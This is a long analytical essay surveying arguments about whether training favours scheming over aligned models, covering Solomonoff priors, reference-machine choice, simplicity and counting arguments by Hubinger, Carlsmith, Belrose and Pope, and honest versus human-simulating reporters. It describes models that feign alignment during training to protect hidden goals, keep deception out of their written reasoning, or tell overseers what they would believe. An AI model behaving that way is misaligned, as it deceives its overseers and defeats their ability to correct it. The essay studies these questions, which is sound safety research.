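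A learner usually has some background knowledge, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests giving this to the machine, either as an extra input or as a long run of earlier observations. If the machine were given all of science, the choice of machine would have little influence on most predictions. This works only where the background knowledge is relevant to the question. If two hypotheses fit all of science equally well, adding it to the observations leaves their likelihood ratio at one.

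Ebtekar and colleagues develop the idea into a general replacement for simplicity. They measure how *accessible* a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that would retrieve it from what the learner already has, which they call the learner's *information vantage point*. A compressed file of *Hamlet* is shorter than the full text, and a one-line download command is enough for someone with an internet connection. Someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

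Formally, the reference machine U gets a second input q, which holds all this information and can be read by any program. M^q is the Solomonoff prior for the machine with q attached. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program can use Python by including the interpreter's location in q instead of a whole interpreter, which takes fewer bits. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the choice of U matters little, because q already contains any better language that we know of.

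Their main result, Theorem 3, compares M^q with any other predictor. Let p be the code of the rival, μ_p its predictions and x the data. The loss L(M^q, x) is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that M^q gave to x, so a lower loss means better prediction. Up to a constant that depends only on U,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) ≤ MI^q(p : x)

MI^q(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of x for a learner that already has q. MI^p(q : x) is the same quantity with p and q exchanged. Subtracting it credits M^q with useful information that the rival lacks.

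Suppose x is a record of 1,000 coin tosses. M^q can do little better than guess, so its loss is about 1,000 bits. A rival p whose code contains the results has almost no loss, but its code also shortens the description of x by about 1,000 bits, so its lead is no larger than the theorem allows. The proof treats p's code as information. A Solomonoff prior with access to that code predicts about as well as p, and its lead over M^q can come only from what the code contains about x. A further theorem shows that no short program can create such information, so a rival can beat M^q by a wide margin only if it has been given information about x.

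In exchange, Ebtekar and colleagues guarantee only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well. They also give M^q unlimited computing time, so a fact that would take a billion years to work out from q counts as accessible if a short program can do it.

A clear advantage of the proposal for forecasts about training is that the vantage point is a fact about the learner's situation, so an analyst can't make schemers simple merely by inventing a machine that stores one under the program "1". But Theorem 3, like Solomonoff's bound, limits the total loss on the data, so it doesn't distinguish between two solutions that agree on those data. Their relative weight still depends on which is more accessible from q, and nobody has measured that for a schemer and an aligned model.

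The measurement would also depend on how q is arranged, which is the old problem in a new form. Suppose q contains complete descriptions of two solutions, one at address 5 and the other at address 5,000,000,000. In a simple code for whole numbers that Ebtekar and colleagues mention, the first address takes 5 bits and the second takes 65. Unless a short search command can locate the second description using fewer bits, its position alone makes it 60 bits less accessible. They make a related remark about Jorge Luis Borges's library of all possible books, where directions to a book are as long as the book itself unless some books have a privileged place. To apply the measure to a real system, one would have to say what q contains and how it is arranged. For a pretrained model, q could include the weights.

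### What counts as an approximation

Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If they do, results about the universal prior might apply to real systems without requiring a choice of natural machine. Sterkenburg objects that the claim, as it stands, has no content. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that emulates only that method within some limit on time and program length, and everything else beyond it. When the Solomonoff prior on this machine is cut off at that limit, it is the same as the original method. Both a neural network and a program that always predicts rain therefore approximate Solomonoff induction in this sense.

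Solomonoff's theory also doesn't determine which approximations are better. The exact prior differs from all computable approximations in that it converges on every computable pattern. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the prior is little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

The objection is much weaker if someone chooses the machine before looking at the network. Nobody would choose the rain machine on independent grounds, and a claim that networks favour short programs in Python, or short programs with access to a stated q, could turn out to be false. Ebtekar and colleagues ask of a similar theory, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" They cite a proof that randomly chosen weights in a wide network tend to compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They leave open whether this bias extends to all short programs, and what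 it means for the training methods people use in practice.

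## Is a scheming model simpler than an aligned one?

Nobody has written out a schemer and an aligned model as programs and compared their lengths. Researchers who argue about which is simpler start from a rough outline of what any capable model would contain, then estimate the size of the part that differs between the two. The figures they mention range from ten bits to about a million. Whether the choice of programming language matters depends largely on where the true figure lies in that range.

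### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* assumes that developers will eventually train models in environments so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. For example, if a game agent is supposed to collect a gold coin that always lies at the right-hand edge of the screen, an agent that simply runs to the right scores as well as one that looks for the coin. Developers can expose the mistake by moving the coin, and after enough such changes only agents that know the coin is the target still do well. But an agent can know this without caring about coins, so both schemers and aligned models can do well.

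Hubinger then divides a model into three parts. The *world model* holds its knowledge of how things work, the *optimiser* searches for actions that achieve a goal, and the third part is the goal itself. If C is the length of each part in bits, then

C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimiser) + C(goal)

Every model that does well has to understand the world and plan, so he assumes that the first two terms are about the same for all of them. They cancel when we compare an aligned model with a schemer:

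simplicity gap = C(aligned model's goal) − C(schemer's goal)

A positive gap means that the schemer is simpler.

In this argument, a model can be aligned in two ways. It may have the trainers' whole goal written into it, which adds the goal's full length to the model's. Or it may contain a *pointer*, a short instruction that picks out something in its world model, such as "whatever the user wants", and pursue whatever that turns out to be. Almost any long-term goal can lead a schemer to behave as the trainers want during training, so its goal can be the shortest one available, perhaps to have as many paperclips or stamps as possible. When the trainers want something more intricate, the aligned model's goal gets longer, with or without a pointer, but the schemer's does not. Hubinger concludes that a schemer is simpler than an aligned model once the trainers' goal is intricate enough.

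When Hubinger presented this in a talk, someone objected that a schemer must be more complex than an aligned model, since it has its own goal and also has to model the training process. He replied that a schemer needs more computation but not more code. A network's weights stay fixed while it runs, but it computes temporary values, called *activations*, for each input. While it runs, a schemer can use general knowledge that every capable model has to work out what the trainers want, and the answer exists only in the activations. The extra computing time counts against schemers on a separate measure, speed.

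### Why the right pointer may be long

Hubinger thinks a significant gap in simplicity remains even if a pointer can stand in for the whole of the trainers' goal, because the pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing. His analogy is a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. This rule is short and usually leads to the duckling's mother, but a duckling that hatches in front of a farmer will follow the farmer. A rule that always finds the mother has to include more information about what a mother is.

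An AI model could aim to do whatever a certain person says, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. These usually coincide, but varied training will include cases where they don't, and a model with the wrong aim then loses reward. Aiming for the reward itself is no easier, since "the reward" could mean the value of a formula or the state of some transistors, and the trainers can set up cases in which neither matches what they want. A schemer avoids this problem because, once it learns what the trainers want, it does that to protect its own goal.

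Hubinger gives these examples while discussing a world where the path training takes matters a great deal. In the comparison of lengths, the same difficulty appears as the length of the shortest pointer that is right in every case. He doesn't estimate that length in bits.

### How many bits a schemer could save

Carlsmith tries to estimate the difference in simplicity between a scheming model and an aligned one in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his longer report on scheming. His estimate depends on what "simple" means. Rewriting simplicity requires a programming language in which to describe the network's algorithm, and it assumes that this description is shorter than the network itself. If the best Python version just listed the weights, rewriting would achieve nothing. Carlsmith questions how well simplicity arguments would hold up without this assumption. He mostly uses parameter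 simplicity, which needs no outside language and concerns a resource that training has to work with, although he leaves open how to measure it.

Trivial simplicity, which he warns against, is easy to mistake for real simplicity. Suppose a town has one murderer, and each of a thousand people is equally likely to be him or her. "The murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because it covers more suspects. Similarly, someone who calls schemers simple may mean only that there are many of them. That is a counting argument, and it doesn't show that any particular schemer has a short description.

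Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model uses to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters, roughly the scale he assumes for OpenAI's GPT-4, and uses at most 1% of them, or ten billion, for concepts as complex as honesty. If it has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average, which Carlsmith considers a generous upper limit. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would therefore save at most 999,999 by leaving honesty out, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

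But a schemer needs the concept of honesty too, because its world model has to represent what the trainers want in order to imitate it. The relevant question is therefore how many extra parameters a model needs to pursue something it already represents. Carlsmith compares the concept of pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfection and impermanence. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to represent. Once a model has both concepts, though, it isn't obvious why pursuing one should take more parameters than pursuing the other, since in each case the model needs only a pointer to a concept it already has.

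Pointers could still differ in length if the model stored its concepts in something like a numbered database, with simpler concepts first. Pleasure might be number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355. In binary, the first number takes 4 digits and the second takes 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer. Carlsmith doesn't think networks literally work this way, but he considers this the best version of the argument that simplicity favors schemers. Many different goals would motivate scheming, so some of them probably have short pointers, while an aligned model has to use the pointer to the trainers' goal, however long it is.

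To see how large this advantage could be, he imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. A different 50-bit string can label each one, so an efficient labeling needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the label for the trainers' goal is of average length and each bit takes one parameter, an aligned model needs at most 50 more parameters than a schemer. In a model with a trillion parameters, those 50 are one part in twenty billion.

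Fifty bits is a rough figure and could be too low or too high. The trainers' goal might need a longer pointer than average, or it might combine several concepts. "Follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way" could need four pointers, which at 50 bits each would take 200 bits, plus whatever is needed to combine them. But 50 bits can distinguish 2⁵⁰ concepts, which is more than a thousand for every parameter in the model. For the roughly 500,000 words in a large English dictionary, 19 bits each would be enough. And if every concept had a pointer of the same length, the schemer would save nothing, because pointing to paperclips would take as many bits as pointing to honesty.

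### Extra machinery

All these estimates assume that a schemer and an aligned model differ only in their goals. Carlsmith isn't sure this is right. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when it would be safe to stop cooperating. If a real network doesn't separate neatly into a planner and a goal, this reasoning might take parameters that an aligned model doesn't need.

A saving of 50 bits is easy to cancel. Curry's fixpoint operator takes half that in binary lambda calculus, so an extra routine only twice its size would use up the schemer's whole advantage. Hubinger would presumably answer that a planner good enough for difficult tasks can already do this reasoning, so it needs no extra routine. That is plausible for a single general-purpose planner but less so for a patchwork of habits and special cases, which he admits real models may resemble.

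*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also distinguishes between the simplicity of a goal alone, which people have usually discussed, and the simplicity of all the weights involved in pursuing it. The second measure raises a further problem for schemers, because a schemer needs some circuitry that tells it when not to pursue reward. If the occasion never arises in training, a network without that circuitry would be simpler and would score just as well. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer might in this way turn into a model that just wants reward.

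### Would training produce a model that wants hydrogen?

If training selects strongly for simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't matter, it should produce the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith supposes for illustration that this goal is "maximise hydrogen". A model trained to collect gold coins should then end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of this prediction. People who describe schemers usually give them goals with some connection to their training, such as acquiring gold things for the rest of time.

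One could reply that whatever matters during training becomes simple for the model, just as people probably find "threat" simpler than "hydrogen" because threats mattered to their ancestors. But the trainers' goal and the reward matter especially during training, so they would become simpler too, and the schemer would lose at least part of its advantage.

Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken a schemer's reason to scheme. A schemer cooperates partly so that training will leave its goal alone, but cooperation doesn't protect the goal if training keeps making it simpler. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that such a model might still cooperate, in case it is the one that the inductive biases favour. Carlsmith doubts that a model would believe it was the favoured one if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest possible.

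It is also unclear why training should favour simple goals at all. Hubinger thinks that networks which favour simple functions generalise well because patterns in real data tend to be simple. That is a good reason to expect simple beliefs about the world, since simple beliefs are more often true. Carlsmith points out that it applies less readily to goals, because there is no true goal for a model to discover unless some form of moral realism is correct. A bias towards simple goals would have to be a side effect of the bias towards simple beliefs.

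### The case for aligned models

The argument that simplicity favours aligned models starts from the same assumption as Hubinger's, that every successful model fully understands what its trainers want. An aligned model can then use that understanding directly as its goal. A schemer needs the same understanding, plus a different goal and a chain of reasoning from that goal back to what the trainers want. On this view, these additions make the schemer more complex than the aligned model.

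The trainers' goal may also be simpler than discussions of scheming often assume. It could be as simple as getting gold coins in the current round of training, rather than something like "act in accordance with human values". According to Carlsmith, Hubinger judged in later work with other researchers that the goal of predicting the next token of text (a word or part of a word) is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is one reason Hubinger is less worried about schemers arising when a language model is first trained to predict text. Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next token should be a much simpler goal than seeking reward.

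Developers can also make the trainers' goal more prominent. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the intended motives could start with a high prior probability because a company may give its model a written specification of how to behave, and a model that has learned to imitate people may already be inclined to behave that way. This is a simplicity argument only if prominent goals also have shorter encodings.

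Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher who rejects Hubinger's argument, has called simplicity good news for alignment. Belrose holds that a model has internalized a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, and that a bias towards simple functions should help it do so. However, Belrose measures simplicity by how smoothly a function varies, not by the length of its program. Belrose and Hubinger could therefore both be right about which models are simple, each by a different measure.

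Where both sides do mean length of description, much of the disagreement is about where a model represents the trainers' goal. If the weights store a concept of honesty, an aligned model's goal can include a pointer to that concept. In Hubinger's answer about activations, the weights instead hold general knowledge, and the model works out what the trainers want each time it runs. An aligned model would then need instructions for picking the right conclusion out of everything it works out, and those instructions might be long. Language models' fluency with concepts like honesty fits stored concepts better, but it doesn't show that a concept is stored in one place where a goal could use it.

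### Comparing 50 bits with the translation constants

A 50-bit gap is small compared with the effect of changing the language. Switching between Tromp's two languages can move a simplicity gap by 747 bits, and the interpreters in C and machine code run to thousands of bits. Tromp reports that the mathematician Leonid Levin stressed the importance of a complexity measure that agrees with other natural measures to within a few hundred bits, but even that agreement would be too loose to settle a difference of 50.

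These are upper limits, but real descriptions can also differ by more than 50 bits. Tromp's interpreter for combinatory logic takes 124 bits in binary lambda calculus. When he translated it into combinatory logic, the standard method produced 536 bits. Better translation rules and a different fixpoint operator reduced this to 263, which is 139 bits more than the original. Compression programs, the usual practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, are no more precise. A 55-bit program in binary lambda calculus prints 65,536 ones, while Tromp found that gzip needs 344 bits for the same output and bzip2 needs 352.

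A change of language needn't move the gap between a schemer and an aligned model by anything like this much. If they share a world model and an optimiser, they share nearly all their code, and a new language lengthens or shortens the shared part equally for both. The gap depends on how the language expresses goals, and even a minor convention can change it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the trainers' goal is at address 12,634 in the database and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred, say at address 100. In ordinary binary, the two addresses take 14 and 7 digits, so the schemer is simpler by 7 bits. But a program usually also has to mark where a number ends. One simple code that Ebtekar and colleagues describe does this with a run of zeros at the front, so the addresses take 27 and 13 bits and the gap grows to 14. Under a program-length prior, changing only how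 whole numbers are written has raised the odds in the schemer's favour from 128:1 to 16,384:1.

The order of the database matters even more. A language that swaps the entries at 100 and 12,634 makes the aligned model simpler than the schemer by exactly as much as the schemer was simpler before. Its interpreter needs little more than the two addresses and an instruction to swap them, so requiring short interpreters would not rule this language out, just as it would not rule out the machine that flips digits.

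It is also unclear which order of concepts is the natural one. Sorting them by how often people write about them would put "help" near the front, while a list based on physics might start with hydrogen. The schemer is simpler if the language has a basic term for paperclips but has to define "what the trainers want" from scratch, while the aligned model is simpler if the language has a basic term for what the trainers want. Because the gap in simplicity is so small, neither side can claim the advantage until somebody names the reference machine and justifies the choice.

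Carlsmith suspects that many people who discuss simplicity assume that it is objective and that every measure captures it imperfectly. He calls this view "simplicity realism" and doesn't rely on it, though he grants that different measures often agree. But measures that agree about large differences in simplicity may easily disagree about a difference of only 50 bits.

A change of language would be less likely to reverse a much larger gap. The gap could be that large if pointers don't work and an aligned model needs a second full copy of the concept of honesty as its goal. At one bit per parameter, a copy anywhere near Carlsmith's upper limit of a million parameters would make the gap far larger than any of the interpreters above. The schemer would then be simpler in any language that didn't have most of the concept built in. A change of language is therefore unlikely to overturn Hubinger's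 conclusion if aligned models can't use short pointers, but could easily overturn it if they can.

### From bits to odds

Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning they have to supply that much selection pressure to get an aligned model instead of a schemer. He doesn't claim to know the number. If it is 10, he thinks something like ensembling, which combines several models, might be enough, but if it is 10,000, developers may have to change training fundamentally. He guesses that training a model to show no deception in its written reasoning supplies about two bits, because the next simplest schemer, which keeps its deception out of the text, is only slightly more complex.

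This way of counting halves the odds for each extra bit, as the Solomonoff prior does. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works like that. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, freeing 50 out of a trillion can hardly affect the reward. The table applies both ways of counting to the figures he and Hubinger mention, assuming one parameter per bit.

| Gap in bits | Where the figure comes from | Odds for the schemer under a strict program-length prior | Share of a trillion parameters | Larger than 747 bits? |
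|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hubinger's mild case | 1,024 to 1 | 1 in 100 billion | No |
| 50 | Carlsmith's estimate for pointers | 10¹⁵ to 1 | 1 in 20 billion | No |
| 10,000 | Hubinger's severe case | 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 | 1 in 100 million | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | Carlsmith's upper limit for a whole concept | 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ to 1 | 1 in a million | Yes |

Under a strict program-length prior, a 50-bit disadvantage makes an aligned model practically impossible unless something else favours it, even though 50 bits are a negligible share of the network's capacity. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably do have somewhat simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small.

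Training could also fall between these two extremes. If each extra bit lowered a model's odds by about 1% instead of halving them, a 50-bit advantage would give the schemer odds of only about 1.6 to 1, and a modest reward advantage for the aligned model could outweigh that. A gap of 10,000 bits would still be decisive, with odds of about 10⁴³ to 1. A forecast therefore needs both the size of the gap on a stated machine and the rate at which training penalises extra length on that machine. Nobody has measured either for a schemer and an aligned model.

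## Does counting solutions avoid the choice of language?

Another argument for expecting schemers counts goals instead of estimating program length, but deciding what to count still requires a choice of programming language. According to this argument, very many goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training as a step towards power, whereas only a few specific goals would make it aligned, so a model that performs well in training is probably a schemer.

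Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, training probably selects a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward. He doesn't accept that inference, because training might favour the smaller group. His own "hazy counting argument" is that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this isn't especially principled, but it accounts for much of his estimate, about 25%, that standard methods would produce a schemer if developers used them to train a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than a human.

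Hubinger also counts models in his talk, comparing them to figures from Christian history. A model that shares its trainers' goals exactly is like Jesus Christ, and Hubinger thinks there is essentially one way to do this. A model that looks up what its trainers want is like Martin Luther reading his Bible, and there are several such models because they could consult different copies. A schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God was a prudent bet. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a model can care about anything as long as it expects to suffer for misbehaving.

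### A parallel argument that fails

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning falsely implies that training should nearly always produce *overfitting*, in which a network reproduces its training examples but fails on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise well, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen.

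Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions get all the training problems right. That number has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that also get over half of the test problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet networks trained on this task generalise.

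Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an added reward for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5% on the new data, even though many of the bad networks lay close to the path that ordinary training took through the space of weights.

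Belrose and Pope think both arguments go wrong by relying on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should assign possibilities equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. Without this principle, they see little reason to expect schemers, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parallel between overfitting and scheming isn't exact, however. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct the game agent that ran to the right instead of looking for the coin. Astronomically many strange rules also fitted those levels, but the agent learned none of them. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that moving the coin would not rule out any capable schemers, because they would pass every level. The game agent was far too simple to scheme, so its good behaviour is little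 evidence about models that could.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied in the same discussion that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He agrees that counting functions predicts overfitting, but thinks counting programs predicts that networks generalise. The difference comes from padding, the bits left over when a program is shorter than the space available.

Suppose that every program sits on a tape of ten bits, and that the machine ignores whatever comes after the program ends. A program that fits a straight line to some data takes 4 bits. A program that memorises each data point takes 8 bits, and the other 2 determine its output on new inputs. The four settings of those 2 bits give four different functions, so a count of functions favours memorising by 4 to 1. But the line program leaves 6 bits that can be anything, so 2⁶ = 64 tapes compute the line,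 while only 2² = 4 tapes memorise. A count of tapes therefore favours the line by 16 to 1.

On a tape of L bits, a program of k bits has 2^(L−k) versions out of 2^L, which is a share of 2^(−k) whatever the length of the tape. A program that is n bits shorter therefore has 2ⁿ times as many versions. The Solomonoff prior gives programs these same weights by feeding the machine coin tosses. Counting programs padded to a fixed length therefore means adopting a simplicity prior, along with the reference machine that sets the programs' original lengths. On a machine where the line takes 8 bits and the memorising program takes 4, the memorising program has the majority instead.

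A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes the same point by treating a network as a one-megabyte Python file. If a lookup table of the training data fills half the file, the other half can contain anything, so there are about 2^4,000,000 versions of that program. A short program that captures the pattern leaves almost the whole file free for comments, so it has vastly more versions.

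### The same count applied to schemers

Hubinger again assumes that schemers and aligned models differ only in their goals. Let *a* be the number of bits in the simplest aligned goal, *l* the number needed to say that the model has some long-term goal, and *b* the number needed to fill in which one. He supposes that

l < a < l + b

so the simplest aligned goal is shorter than any complete schemer's goal. Schemers still win the count. Take l = 10, a = 20 and b = 15, and give every goal 25 bits of tape. The aligned goal leaves 5 bits free and has 32 versions. Each particular schemer's goal has only one version, but all 2¹⁵ ways of filling in the last 15 bits produce a schemer, which makes 32,768. Schemers as a group are ahead by 1,024 to 1, or 2^(a−l), although the aligned goal is 32 times as common as any one of theirs.

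Another commenter illustrates the idea by noting that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "is", the machine reads whatever is next in memory and uses that as the goal.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this calculation counts the schemers as a group but allows only one goal for models that don't scheme. A model's picture of the world may contain many things that track reward almost perfectly, and a model that pursued any of them would do well in training without scheming. In the example, 1,024 such goals of 20 bits each would have 32,768 versions in total, exactly matching the schemers. Models with these goals wouldn't be perfectly aligned, but Greenblatt thinks they might be safe enough in practice. Hubinger accepted the point and said that he had chosen the simplest possible model to show that the counting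 argument is consistent with generalisation.

### Whether the argument transfers to networks

Belrose objected to calling this prior indifferent, since it gives exponentially more weight to short programs. Hubinger answered that the extra weight follows from treating every bit on the tape as a fair coin toss. Both descriptions fit, because the distribution is even over tapes but very uneven over programs. Mathematics alone gives no reason to spread the weight evenly over tapes rather than over programs or functions.

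Belrose mainly objected that there is no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines to carry over to neural networks. Hubinger granted that the inductive biases of real networks don't depend purely on simplicity. But he thought that most ways of making the model more realistic would leave the conclusion unchanged, and he invited Belrose to present a mathematical model that led to a different conclusion. Belrose replied that an obviously incorrect formal model is much worse than no formal model, and pointed to rigorous research on networks' bias toward smooth functions.

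Another participant called Hubinger's invitation a strange burden of proof, since one can find a fault in a model without having a better one. The same participant thought that putting informal guesses into algebra made them harder to criticise. The guesses were these: that a network divides into a world model, a search procedure and a goal; that description length matters to what training finds; and that intuitive judgements of simplicity match program lengths on some machine. Hubinger compared the formalism to a proof checker, which can confirm that a conclusion follows without showing that the assumptions are true. That seems a fair description of the padding argument, which exposes a real mistake in the count that predicts overfitting but gives no support for the assumption that l is smaller than a.

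Hubinger also acknowledges that somebody has to choose the universal machine. He proposes choosing one whose prior generalises about as well as machine learning does, which would exclude machines on which memorising is simple. But the known successes of machine learning are on ordinary tasks, and a machine that swapped the codes for the trainers' goal and some schemer's goal would predict those successes equally well. This evidence therefore does not settle the disputed part of the choice.

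He would be happy to count the settings of a network's actual weights, but he doesn't think anyone understands that space well enough. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, believes a sound counting argument exists and depends on compression, though he too thinks researchers don't yet know enough about networks' biases to state it formally.

### What to treat as equally likely

Carlsmith also replied to Belrose and Pope. He accepted that a hazy count would once have given substantial weight to overfitting, but he didn't think this would have been unreasonable before the evidence came in. If all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. Carlsmith doubts that we should change this guess much if we learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the town has ten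 times as many cinemas as golf courses. But he agrees that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any count, and he would rather see Belrose and Pope develop that evidence than argue about indifference.

In reply to Carlsmith's example of the murderer in a town of a thousand people, Belrose said that it makes sense to count people there because a detective needs to identify an individual. Goals have no such natural unit. Restaurants are already separated into buildings, but it is unclear whether "make paperclips for a century" and "make paperclips for ever" are two goals or variants of one.

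The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others, which offers a possible defence of counting goals. If a network kept its goal in a separate slot and the contents of that slot drove its behaviour, we could count goals without counting behaviours, and the comparison with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, because a planner that can serve any goal needs more resources than one specialised for the task at hand. They regard a goal as a summary of behaviour. Carlsmith finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that people buy flights to New York because they want to go there.

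*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the difficulty to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. If we pick those two points at random on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4. Each method makes a uniform random choice, but of a different thing, so the puzzle has no answer until somebody specifies how to draw the chord.

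A commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space one might choose. The essay's author replied that this is just a counting argument about spaces. The author argued that only a tiny fraction of the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

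### One set of models, three majorities

In a hypothetical case, eight models all earn full reward for collecting gold coins. One is aligned, two have reward itself as their goal but differ in what they count as reward, and five are schemers with different long-term goals.

Goals are the easiest to count. For programs, suppose again that tapes have ten bits, and that the aligned model takes 3 bits, each reward-seeker 6 and each schemer 7. For weight settings, suppose the network has three weights, each a whole number from 0 to 9. The network is aligned if the first weight is 0. It seeks reward if the first weight is between 1 and 4, with two of those values for each kind of reward. It schemes if the first weight is 5 and the second is between 0 and 4, with one value of the second weight for each goal. Every other setting fails in training.

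| What we count | Aligned | Reward-seekers | Schemers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 2 | 5 | Schemers, 63% |
| Ten-bit programs | 128 | 32 | 40 | Aligned, 64% |
| Weight settings | 100 | 400 | 50 | Reward-seekers, 73% |

The numbers are invented, but nothing about the eight models changes from one row to the next. The second row also depends on the machine. If another machine swaps the aligned model's program with one schemer's, the aligned model has 8 tapes and the schemers have 160, an 80% majority. We also don't have to count all the weight settings equally. Developers usually start training from random weights in which small values are more common than large ones. If the first weight were 0 half the time and took its other nine values equally often, the aligned model would have two thirds of the probability among the settings that pass training.

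"Equally many" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies a space and a measure on it, and doing so means choosing a reference machine. If all eight goals are equally likely, each has a probability of one in eight, which is what a simplicity prior gives on a machine where every goal has a three-bit name. Someone who counts goals has implicitly chosen that machine. Weight settings have one advantage over goals and programs, because developers draw the starting weights from a known distribution. Researchers would have to measure what share of those draws would compute a schemer and how far gradient descent departs from that share.

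## Is honest answering simpler than saying what people would believe?

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every question that people can check. The translator needs a way to turn the AI system's internal concepts into human ones, while the simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see. Which of them takes more bits to write down depends heavily on whether the reference machine already contains a model of people. Researchers have therefore tried other measures, such as computing time and circuit size, hoping to find one that reliably favours honesty.

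### What each reporter has to contain

Christiano and colleagues make the comparison concrete by supposing that both the AI system and its human overseers reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. In a person's net, the location of the diamond might be a single node with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI system's net might have a separate node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches those points for the diamond and works out which human category its location falls into. The simulator works only from the predicted video.

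The translator seems simpler at first. It needs only definitions of human concepts in the AI system's terms, whereas the simulator needs the concepts, the relationships between them and a method of inference. A translator that answers questions only about diamonds could need only a few definitions, but the simulator needs most of the human model to answer even one question.

However, the AI system may already have a model of people. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) points out that a system that has to predict people anyway can reuse that model to produce the answers they would give. To answer honestly, it may have to build new machinery to put its own thoughts into words.

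Hubinger worked through this case in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). The honest model and the simulating model share a world model W, which supplies facts, and a procedure that deduces further facts from them. Only the last step differs. The honest version, f⁺, translates the question into the system's internal language, finds the answer and translates it back. The simulating version, f⁻, treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a deduced fact of the form "a human would answer this question with A". The shared parts cancel, which leaves

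simplicity gap = K(f⁺ | W) − K(f⁻ | W)

where K(f | W) is the length of the shortest program for f that can read W. A positive gap means that the simulator is simpler.

If neither could read W, Hubinger would expect f⁺ to be longer, because it has to contain a complete mapping between the internal language and English. But a world model that includes people must include a lot about how they use language, and Hubinger thinks f⁺ could very plausibly get the mapping from there. Suppose the mapping takes 10,000 bits. If W contains it in usable form, f⁺ might need only a 50-bit pointer to it. If W doesn't, the gap could be close to 10,000 bits. Switching between Tromp's two languages can change a comparison by 747 bits, less than a thirteenth as much.

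Hubinger describes two ways the mapping could be unusable. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, with no separate component for English. Or it might represent their use of language together with their mistakes. The easiest way to reuse the mapping would then be to copy the mistakes too, so the supposed translator would give the same answers as the simulator.

### A machine with a model of people built in

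Suppose that on some plain machine a model of people takes 10,000 bits and the translator's dictionary takes 4,000. Each reporter also needs 100 bits of instructions. The table shows what happens when the machine provides the model, the dictionary, or both. It ignores the few bits needed to call them.

| What the machine provides | Direct translator | Human simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
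| Neither | 4,100 bits | 10,100 bits | Translator, by 6,000 |
| A model of people | 4,100 bits | 100 bits | Simulator, by 4,000 |
| The dictionary | 100 bits | 10,100 bits | Translator, by 10,000 |
| Both | 100 bits | 100 bits | Neither |

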